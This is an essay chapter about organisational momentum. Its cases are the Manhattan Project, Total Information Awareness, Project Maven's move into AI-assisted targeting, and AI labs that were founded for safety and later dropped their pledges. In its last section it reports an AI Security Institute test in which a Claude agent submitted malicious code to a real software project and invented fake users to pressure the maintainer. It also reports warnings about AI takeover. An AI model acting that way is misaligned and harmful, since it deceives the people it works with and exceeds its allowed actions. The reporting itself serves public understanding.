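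Franck had taken his post on condition that he could put his views to the government before anyone used the bomb. In June 1945, he chaired a committee of seven that argued against a surprise attack on Japan. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that such an attack would lose America support abroad, start an arms race and make it harder to agree on international control. The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area first.

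Franck took the report to Washington the next day. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, lied that Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering note that Byers believes he wrote to blunt its effect. On 1 June, Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. A panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, then considered the alternatives and reported within days that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel doubted that a technical demonstration would end the war. This was a serious objection, since a demonstration might have failed or left Japan's leaders unimpressed, but two of the four panel members had already worked closely with the officials the report was meant to persuade.

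Szilard tried to reach the president directly, but Roosevelt died in April 1945 before opening a letter from Einstein that asked him to meet Szilard. Byrnes was unsympathetic. By July, Szilard had given up hope of changing the government's mind, but he wanted scientists to put their moral objections on record, as he later explained in a passage that Indiana University reprints. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers in Chicago asked that America not use atomic bombs unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them.

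The petition did worse at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, the physicist who was supposed to gather signatures there, told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists knew too little to meddle in politics. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves thought such interference would undermine the project and its secrecy. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima. Oppenheimer's argument is hard to reconcile with his seat on the panel advising Stimson, where he gave political advice on behalf of scientists.

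### The case for finishing the bomb

The war with Japan gave some scientists a good reason to continue after Germany's defeat. American forces were still fighting on Okinawa in June 1945, and commanders planned to invade Japan's main islands on 1 November. In the second half of the documentary *The Day after Trinity*, the physicist Robert Krohn recalls the soldiers waiting to land: "Those people were happy for the bomb, believe me." Dyson says that many Los Alamos veterans were angry when Oppenheimer said after the war that physicists had "known sin". They thought they had done honest technical work to win the war and were no guiltier than anyone else who built weapons.

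The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of the air war, concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, without the atomic bombs or an invasion. Historians still dispute this. Without that finding, a scientist in 1945 could reasonably believe that a quick end to the war would save more lives than the bomb took, and so still see a purpose in the project.

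But this doesn't describe everyone who stayed. Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's brother and a physicist on the project, said that "nobody slowed up one little bit" when Germany surrendered, and that this was not because they understood the bomb's significance against Japan. He said the machinery had trapped them and they were anxious to make it work. In hindsight, he thought they had been right to build the bomb but might have done well to stop after Germany's surrender. The war with Japan was probably a real reason to continue for some scientists and a convenient one for others, and nobody can now count how many were in each group.

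### Sunk costs and escalation

In March 1945, James Byrnes, head of the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that spending on the Manhattan Project was approaching $2 billion and that the project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed. This looks like the sunk-cost error of treating money already spent as a reason to spend more. The tax office avoided that error by ignoring what the town's cameras had cost, but a government that ignores its past spending can still have a good reason to finish an expensive project.

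Suppose a weapon costs $2 billion to build and is worth $5 billion to a government racing an enemy to build it. After the government has spent $1.8 billion, the enemy drops out, and the weapon is now worth only $500 million. The government would not have started a $2 billion project for that. But finishing the weapon costs only another $200 million, so the government still gains $300 million by continuing.

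In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the American organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested whether people put too much into a failing course by holding its future prospects constant. He had 240 business students play a financial officer at a company whose earnings had declined. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million for research. Staw then moved the story forward five years, told some of them that their chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. The remaining students made only the second decision, after learning that an earlier officer had made the first and seeing the same good or bad results.

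| Who made the first choice | Average sum to the chosen division if it had done well | Average sum to the chosen division if it had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| An earlier officer | $8.35 million | $8.89 million |

Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it $4.18 million more than students who had inherited the same failure. They were the only group to give the chosen division more than half the money. Staw explained this as self-justification, meaning they wanted to show their first decision had been right. If they had simply preferred that division from the start, for good reasons, they should also have favoured it strongly when it did well, but the gap then was only $0.83 million.

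Later experiments gave mixed results. In 1993, J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues reported little sign of the effect in seven comparisons, three of which repeated Staw's design. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis of decades of research by Dustin Sleesman, Donald Conlon and colleagues, found that people tend to escalate their commitment when they were responsible for starting the failing course, have already invested more, or are closer to finishing. They tend to escalate less when they have information about what else they could do with the money. The effect is real on average but depends on the situation, and most of the evidence comes from people making hypothetical decisions.

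Staw's experiment fits Groves and Byrnes better than it fits Wilson or Feynman. Groves had made major decisions about the project, and he said outright that abandoning the bomb would damage reputations. But the bomb was not a failing investment, so his wish to finish it is weaker evidence of escalation than if the project had been failing. The junior physicists had authorised nothing, and being close to finishing probably mattered more to them than the money already spent. Szilard and Rotblat, two of the people most responsible for starting the work, did the opposite of what Staw's students did. Szilard had helped persuade Roosevelt to begin, and Rotblat told Sherwin that having started the work in Liverpool made him feel more responsible for what came of it, which was partly why he left.

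### Total Information Awareness

In the Manhattan Project, the sponsors wanted to continue and a few builders objected. With Total Information Awareness (TIA), a Pentagon data-mining programme, the objection came from Congress, which controlled the money. In early 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up an office to run TIA under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. A jury had convicted Poindexter of lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, though an appeals court reversed the verdict. His office wanted to let analysts search many databases at once, including travel and purchase records, for patterns that might reveal terrorists planning an attack.

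Newspapers drew attention to the programme in November 2002, and many people were horrified. Early the next year, Congress restricted it and demanded a report. DARPA delivered the report in May 2003 and changed the programme's name to *Terrorism Information Awareness*. The report described a privacy protection project, including a device that would stand between analysts and the data, hide people's identities and record each search. That September, Congress cut off the programme's funds in the defence appropriations act for 2004, and the office closed.

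The act's public text included an exception. Section 8131 allowed spending on "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", and left the details to a classified annex. It limited these tools to lawful military operations abroad and to foreign intelligence work that was either wholly overseas or wholly directed at people who weren't American citizens. Congress ended the programme by name but openly allowed some work of the same kind to continue.

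What happened next is known mostly from press reports. The Associated Press reported in February 2004 that intelligence agencies had taken over some of the office's projects. Two years later, Shane Harris of National Journal reported that two of them had moved to a research group at the headquarters of the NSA, the agency that had earlier set aside ThinThread's encryption. He wrote that the prototype of the whole system had been renamed "Basketball" and that Genoa II, a set of tools to help analysts work together, had become "Topsail". His evidence included an email in which a contractor's executive told colleagues about one of the new names.

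At a Senate hearing in February 2006, Senator Ron Wyden asked whether intelligence agencies had taken over Poindexter's projects. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, said he didn't know. His deputy Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when Congress closed the office, offered to answer in closed session, which neither confirmed nor denied it. Given Harris's documents and the exception in the act, parts of the programme very likely continued. It is much less clear what the NSA did with them, or whether anyone used them on Americans.

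If Harris is right, the tools survived the closing of Poindexter's office because other agencies still wanted them and the war on terrorism that had justified them was still going on. The programme lost its name, its director and its privacy project, which, Harris reported, nobody continued. Lawmakers had objected to the programme mainly because it threatened privacy, but the public wording of the exception doesn't mention privacy, so they protected the search tools and left the research meant to limit them without money.

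## How Project Maven went from sorting drone video to targeting

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video. The project is now in its tenth year, whereas Congress closed Total Information Awareness within two years of its start. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used software that grew out of Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

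Much of the public record comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who drew on more than 200 interviews with the programme's insiders and opponents. The Pentagon classified the programme's budget, and reporters have been unable for years to get its documents through freedom of information requests. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) praises the book's neutrality but wonders whether military leaders sometimes gave Manson a selective view.

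### A white dot on the screen

Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran the programme from 2017 until late 2021. His frustration with military records went back to Afghanistan, where homemade bombs were killing American troops and he kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the computer Cukor had taken to Kandahar by helicopter was useful mainly as a heater. In 2011 Cukor helped bring in data software from Palantir. The software showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

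By then, drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never watched. Cukor proposed having AI watch the footage first. One of his colleagues paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, who approved Project Maven in April 2017. Its first task was to detect 38 classes of objects, according to a Pentagon press release quoted by 9to5Google.

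The purpose was easy to defend. Cukor gave some of the companies he hired a book about the rescue of Yazidi women abducted by the Islamic State group, because he thought better intelligence might have made an American rescue possible. But when one applicant was asked why they wanted to work on the team, they wrote, "I want to reduce the non-American population", and the team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered them the job.

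Work wanted the software in real use by the end of 2017, and the team sent it to special operations forces in Somalia. Manson says they chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people, and because someone on the team knew a commander. The software examined each frame of video separately, so a label flickered when the model recognised a truck in one frame and missed it in the next. The operators found this distracting and disconnected the software.

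The team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit among them and adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The breakthrough came during a live raid, when the software marked someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. More than half of its detections were still wrong. The operators accepted this because an analyst could dismiss a wrong box at a glance, while missing a gunman could get someone killed. That reasoning holds only if someone checks every box.

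Maven would have ended in Somalia if its users' first verdict had been final. It continued because its staff had a powerful sponsor, a deadline and a strong belief in the idea, a small-scale example of organisational momentum. Continuing must have looked much like escalation of commitment at the time, but the software's later improvement suggests that the team was right to think it could work. During 2018 Maven's use spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

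### Google and "non-offensive uses"

Cukor wanted Google more than any other partner. Google's research labs showed no interest, but its cloud division was looking for customers and took the work. Google's engineers helped with the detection software. Cukor also hoped for what Manson calls a kind of Google Earth for war, a map showing the coordinates of whatever the AI had found.

Gizmodo, a technology news site, revealed the contract on 6 March 2018. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2018) that people would review the images the software picked out, and that the work was "for non-offensive uses only". That fairly described the task at the time. But Work told Manson that for him AI had always been about pursuing autonomy, including a system that would identify targets and match them with weapons. Officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson says she can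 trace "quite robustly" that targeting was the intention from the start.

If she is right, the move to targeting was function creep only from the engineers' point of view. As at Los Alamos, they had been given one purpose while their sponsors had a further one, but many of Google's employees guessed the further purpose. By mid-April, when *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) described the dispute, more than 3,000 of them had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the number later reached about 4,000. According to The Quint, they demanded a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

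Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, told a staff meeting that she was sorry the company had signed the contract before it had any ethical guidelines. She promised to take on no similar work until it did. Some employees were still worried afterward that Google was seeking a much bigger Pentagon cloud contract. They had some reason to be, since a defence official had described Maven as a "pathfinder" that could lead to further work.

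*Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) puts the number of employees who resigned in protest at "dozens", while Best Practice AI, citing CNN, gives a dozen. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published AI principles. They ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Kelleher noted that it was unclear which weapons this covered or whose norms would count. A tool that labels trucks for an analyst could be allowed under these principles, but one that sends the trucks' coordinates to a rocket battery would be hard to justify.

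Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until its Maven contract ended in March 2019. Another company then maintained them for Maven until early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped its Maven work. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition. In 2026, it agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

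The replaceability argument held up fairly well here. Thousands of Google employees objected together and the company withdrew, but the Pentagon could still turn to Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. In the example of the 500 engineers, refusals begin to matter once no replacements are left, and the protest at Google never came close to leaving the Pentagon without a contractor.

### Palantir's map

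After Google decided to leave, Cukor went to see Palantir, which had sued the US Army in 2016 to get its software considered. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data as well as display it. It spent about six months developing a pilot in competition with other companies. Palantir's Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, and one insider told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". Cukor spent hours at the company on Friday nights, and critics accused him of favouring it. He denies this, and Manson understands that no complaint was ever upheld.

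Google had doubts about Maven, a small contract that upset its staff. Palantir, which replaced Google, had a strong reason to expand the programme because it offered a way back into the Pentagon. In Bernard Williams's story, George's colleague warns of this kind of replacement.

Palantir's pilot became the Maven Smart System, which in plain terms is a live map on a screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how it works:

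1. The software gathers drone and satellite video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that might be a target.
3. A user selects a box, checks what it contains and can accept or correct the label.
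4. The software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the target and ranks them, for instance by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A user picks one, orders the strike and then watches the result on the same screen.

Before this, people copied detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Cukor has said that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Putting everything on one screen was an improvement, and it also made the move to targeting easy. The hard part is finding the truck and working out its position. Once the software has done that for an analyst, passing the position to someone with a weapon takes very little extra work, as with the tax office and the town's cameras.

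In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting. An assessment of its exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, found that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the most efficient one of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. That is roughly one person doing the work of a hundred, the same ratio Richard Gatling promised for his gun.

### Points of interest in Ukraine

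Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave the corps a real war to support. By May, after some technical trouble, the corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians possible targets, which it called "points of interest" because the United States didn't want to appear to be fighting Russia. A typical message gave the elevation, the time of the sighting and a slightly imprecise location. With Maven's help, the corps sent 70 on some days and a record 267 in one day.

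The Ukrainians decided what to hit, so a different army from the one running the software made the final human judgement. Maven helped a country defend itself against an invasion, which is probably its supporters' best argument. The system still had faults, Manson told Hendrix, but its backers could now argue inside the Pentagon that it was useful in a large war, which years of demonstrations had not enabled them to do. Maven then spread through the American armed forces.

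### Where a person decides

A commander still makes the final decision to strike and bears responsibility for it, but Maven has changed the steps before that. When Manson visited the people developing the system in 2023 and 2024, they counted six points in their decision process where a person acted. Computers were taking over at three of them, and at one of the six the person's role was becoming supervisory. One officer described approving the software's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

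American officials often promise that there will always be a human "in the loop", but Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson points out could be satisfied by supervision alone. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed with her that Maven was a weapons system and expected all of it to be automated eventually. That can happen without any single large decision, because each step handed to the computer looks like a small gain in speed.

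The war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. By then Maven also included large language models, among them Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon over Claude's use. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could ask for lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could process the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

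CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Manson is more cautious, saying AI isn't necessarily the reason for the number. Planners can also prepare targets long before a war starts. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, so this doesn't show how long anyone had to think. The Pentagon hasn't said how long its officers spent checking each target, so outsiders can't tell whether they used their own judgement or approved targets as a formality.

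### Whether better detection spares civilians

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Maven was not involved, but a member of its team later wrote on LinkedIn that the ten "would have been alive" if Google's resistance had not delayed the project's work on drone cameras.

He may be partly right. The Air Force's inspector general found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss. Software that marks every person on the screen might have made someone stop. But the main mistake came hours earlier, when the people tracking a white Toyota took the aid worker driving it for a bomber and his water containers for explosives. Even if a perfect detector had labelled the car, the man and the containers correctly, the operators could still have drawn the wrong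 conclusion.

His claim also conflicts with the replaceability argument, because the Google protesters' refusal can't have led to ten deaths if it changed nothing. If it did delay the programme enough to matter, the protesters must accept blame for harm as well as credit.

A similar error occurred on the first day of the Iran war, when an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. Klare reports that the school reached an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role unclear, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. In both Minab and Kabul, the military had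 the right location but misidentified what was there. Combining data better could help prevent such errors if one of the sources is up to date. It can also lead to a strike based on an outdated map more quickly, while people who have come to trust the system check less, a tendency known as automation bias.

Whether Maven reduces civilian deaths depends on both the number of strikes it leads to and their accuracy. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a day, and 4 per cent of them kill civilians by mistake. If new software halves that rate but lets the force carry out 1,000 strikes a day, the number that kill civilians by mistake rises from 4 a day to 20.

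| | Targets a day | Mistaken strikes a day | Mistaken strikes if the list is fixed at 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 100 | 4 | 400 over 100 days |
| With the software | 1,000 | 20 | 200 over 10 days |

If the target list is fixed, the software halves the number of mistakes and the bombing ends sooner. If commanders keep adding targets for as long as the war lasts, the software produces five times as many mistakes a day, and the error rate would have to fall to 0.4 per cent to keep daily mistakes at their earlier level. Armies with Gatling guns did not shrink to match their new firepower, and a system that generates a new target list after every strike also suggests that commanders will keep adding targets.

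The numbers in the table are invented, because the Pentagon has published neither error rate. Kraus concludes that the net effect of automation on civilian deaths is unclear, and no public evidence contradicts this. The system could make such questions easier to answer. People told Manson that it tags every piece of data, so an investigator could trace a mistake to its source. But this only helps the public if the military shares what it finds. One Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people "always say it will save lives" without specifying how. The Maven team has since offered plausible ways, but has not said how many lives the system has saved.

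### From experiment to budget line

The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had over 100,000, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Mazol linked the last rise to the war with Iran, but the war does not seem to have increased the growth rate. The number of users grew to about two and a half times its size in the eight months before January and about doubled in the eight months after.

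Part of the reason is that, as in Arthur's model, a shared map becomes more useful to each unit as more units put their data on it. "Everybody wants this," Mazol said. Another part is that the alternatives are disappearing. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A commander who turned against Maven would now have to find people who remember how the older systems worked and get those systems running again.

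Maven is also gaining uses that have little to do with finding objects in video, including logistics, military readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In October 2026 the Marine Corps told commands at every level to give authorised staff their own Maven accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO bought a version in 2025, and Poland signed a contract in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

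On 9 March 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make the system a programme of record by the end of September. Palantir says the part of Maven that produces the detection software had already gained that status in 2023. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this status "as permanent a position as a program can get". A former senior defence official warned that making Palantir's software the military's main command platform "would lock them in for a decade".

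Feinberg argued for the change partly on grounds of control, and his memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. These are reasonable requirements for software that helps to choose targets, but the promise came after Maven had already helped to choose thousands. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, thinks Maven would not have grown as it did if it had become a programme of record earlier, because it succeeded by having very little structure. She also thinks it is now moving into areas that Congress would want to oversee more closely. Collingridge's dilemma usually attributes late control to ignorance of the harm, but Maven became popular partly because controls were absent.

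The change may not have gone smoothly. In August, anonymous sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had disclosed very little about progress beyond scattered deployments (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). A Pentagon official said the department was still evaluating how to get the best value for taxpayers.

The Pentagon's planned spending on Maven has grown quickly. Palantir's contract for the system started in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million over five years, and a year later the Pentagon raised this to nearly $1.3 billion. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) describes the wider budget line that pays for Maven licences, engineering and cloud computing. The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on it in the 2025 fiscal year and $240 million in 2026. For 2027 it asked for more than $2 billion, over $1.5 billion of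 it to widen access to Maven, and it expects to request more than $1.9 billion in each of the four years after that. If Congress approves the money each year, the five-year total will be more than $9.6 billion.

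## How AI laboratories founded for safety came to race and to supply armed forces

Project Maven's sponsors probably had targeting in mind from the start, but Anthropic, whose language model Claude was part of Maven during the war with Iran, was founded in 2021 to work on making AI safe. Its founders had left OpenAI, which was itself created in 2015 as a non-profit that would put humanity's interests ahead of its own. Both companies had warned in writing about the dangers of a race, yet they now build some of the most capable AI models in the world, compete hard with each other, and have sold their models to the Pentagon.

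### What the founders promised

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a research company that would try to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its staff would publish their work, and it would share any patents with the world. Donors including Elon Musk and Peter Thiel had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. They thought human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage. When such AI arrived, they wanted there to be a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

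In OpenAI's announcement, the founders originally wrote that they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprints the press release with this wording, which also appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). On OpenAI's website the sentence now ends at "possible". An editor may only have been tidying an awkward phrase, but the edit removed the only reference to safety from that statement of aims.

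In 2018 OpenAI published a charter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge, because advocating safety would not be enough. The two commitments are hard to combine, since a laboratory at the cutting edge gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

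Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well. It feared races in which companies or countries would deploy systems they couldn't trust. It also admitted that safety research on advanced models might speed up dangerous technology. To limit this risk, Anthropic generally didn't publish work that made models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it mainly for safety research, and began to deploy it only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

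People can still dispute whether these companies are building a Torment Nexus, because most of the harm the companies feared hasn't happened. If it does happen, they can't use Collingridge's dilemma as an excuse, because they described the danger themselves.

### The argument for being at the frontier

Anthropic's case for building the thing it worried about goes roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it. The computing power used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year, larger models were reliably better, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble telescope.
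2. Researchers can't learn to make such systems safe by studying small ones. Large models behave in ways that small ones don't, and some safety methods work only on large models.
3. Safety researchers therefore need an organisation that can train the largest models, which takes a great deal of money.
4. Such an organisation can show other developers better methods, and can give governments evidence if the models turn out to be dangerous.
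5. If careful people stay out, the same models arrive anyway, and less careful people decide how to build and release them.

Companies that say powerful AI is coming anyway are making the same argument as an engineer who says someone else will do the work. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made it in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, in an email to Elon Musk that later came out in Musk's lawsuit against the company. He wrote that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

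Critics reply that each new lab could truthfully say the race had already begun, but that each also added a competitor to it. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, whose founders also worried about AI's dangers. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google. By Anthropic's account, its founders led OpenAI's effort to train GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model. They then left and started a competitor. Musk founded another, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI's former research director Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

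In a note titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the company's reasoning unpersuasive because it barely discussed incentives. Matuschak argued that founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, so a promise to resist that pressure needed more justification. Matuschak also found no explanation of how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or why those laboratories would pay attention to its safety work.

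A hypothetical example shows why that last omission matters. Suppose four companies are equally likely to build the first superhuman AI, and each has a 20 per cent chance that its system causes a catastrophe. A more careful company, with a risk of only 10 per cent, then joins the race. Each of the five is now equally likely to be first.

| How the four rivals respond to the newcomer | Each rival's risk | Overall risk |
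|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | 20% | 18% |
| They cut safety work to keep up | 23% | 20.4% |
| They copy the newcomer's safety methods | 17% | 15.6% |

The newcomer's own care lowers the overall risk by only two points, and if its entry pushes each rival's risk above 22.5 per cent, the overall risk ends up higher than it would have been without the newcomer. The table also leaves out the chance that a more crowded race produces the first such system sooner, which would give every company fewer years to work out how to control it.

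### A safety technique that sold chatbots

The best-known example of safety research speeding up the race is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A new language model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a question with three more questions. To change this, people compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model on those choices to predict which answer people would prefer, then adjust the language model so that the second model gives its answers high scores.

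Paul Christiano, who led much of this work at OpenAI, wanted to teach machines things that people can recognise but can't easily write down. In 2017, he and colleagues used less than an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This gave commercial laboratories a strong reason to adopt the method. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained the same way and released that November, reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, and Google rushed to release its own chatbot.

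In early 2023 Christiano still thought his work on RLHF had done more good than harm. He argued that researchers couldn't study harder safety problems until they had a basic method working and could see where it failed. He also thought that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that if everyone had avoided it, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden change. His wild guess was that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought those days mattered little, because very few people were working on AI risk in 2018.

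One critic thought ChatGPT alone had accelerated AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free chat window that anyone could use. He thought training on good example conversations would have worked about as well, and that the public would soon have discovered what language models could do. He added that if people counted every cause of the AI boom this generously, the total would far exceed the whole boom.

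That last point is weaker than it looks, because individual contributions can properly add up to more than the total. In Parfit's lift example, each of the four rescuers saves all hundred miners. Christiano's point about timing is stronger, because several laboratories already had capable language models and someone would probably have turned one into a popular chatbot within a year or two. The acceleration was still real, and Christiano didn't deny it.

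Anthropic considered RLHF safety research because later safety methods built on it. It also hoped that developers would invest more in safety once they saw that safety work made models more valuable. That can happen, but the added commercial value also draws more money into building stronger models.

Christiano was far more worried by November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called RLHF a temporary band-aid because training rewards a model for high scores, which is different from wanting to help. Christiano's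 example was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a real software project and then created fake users to persuade its human maintainer to accept it. The institute said no harm resulted.

Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought the risk would be considerably higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He wanted laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models from theft. Otherwise, a laboratory that noticed its models going wrong might be afraid to slow down, because China could have stolen the same technology. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes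 him as saying of the algorithm work, "I think they should stop that right now".

He had never claimed that RLHF would be enough to control very powerful systems, so his warning doesn't show that he was wrong in 2023. But it weakens the hope that a laboratory could use a basic method to buy time for a better one. According to Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

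### Safety commitments under competition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, matched levels of AI ability with safeguards. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

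Anthropic dropped that promise in the version of 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong case that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous either. By the time longer laboratory trials ended, more powerful models had appeared. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the highest security standard alone, because the RAND research institute had described that standard as "currently not possible".

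The company also said that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead". The original pledge was useful because it didn't depend on competitors. A laboratory that believes careful developers should be at the frontier will have a reason to continue as long as someone less careful is still in the race. Anthropic had described one exception in 2023, saying that if the evidence showed that nobody could make powerful AI safe, it would sound the alarm and try to get the whole world to stop.

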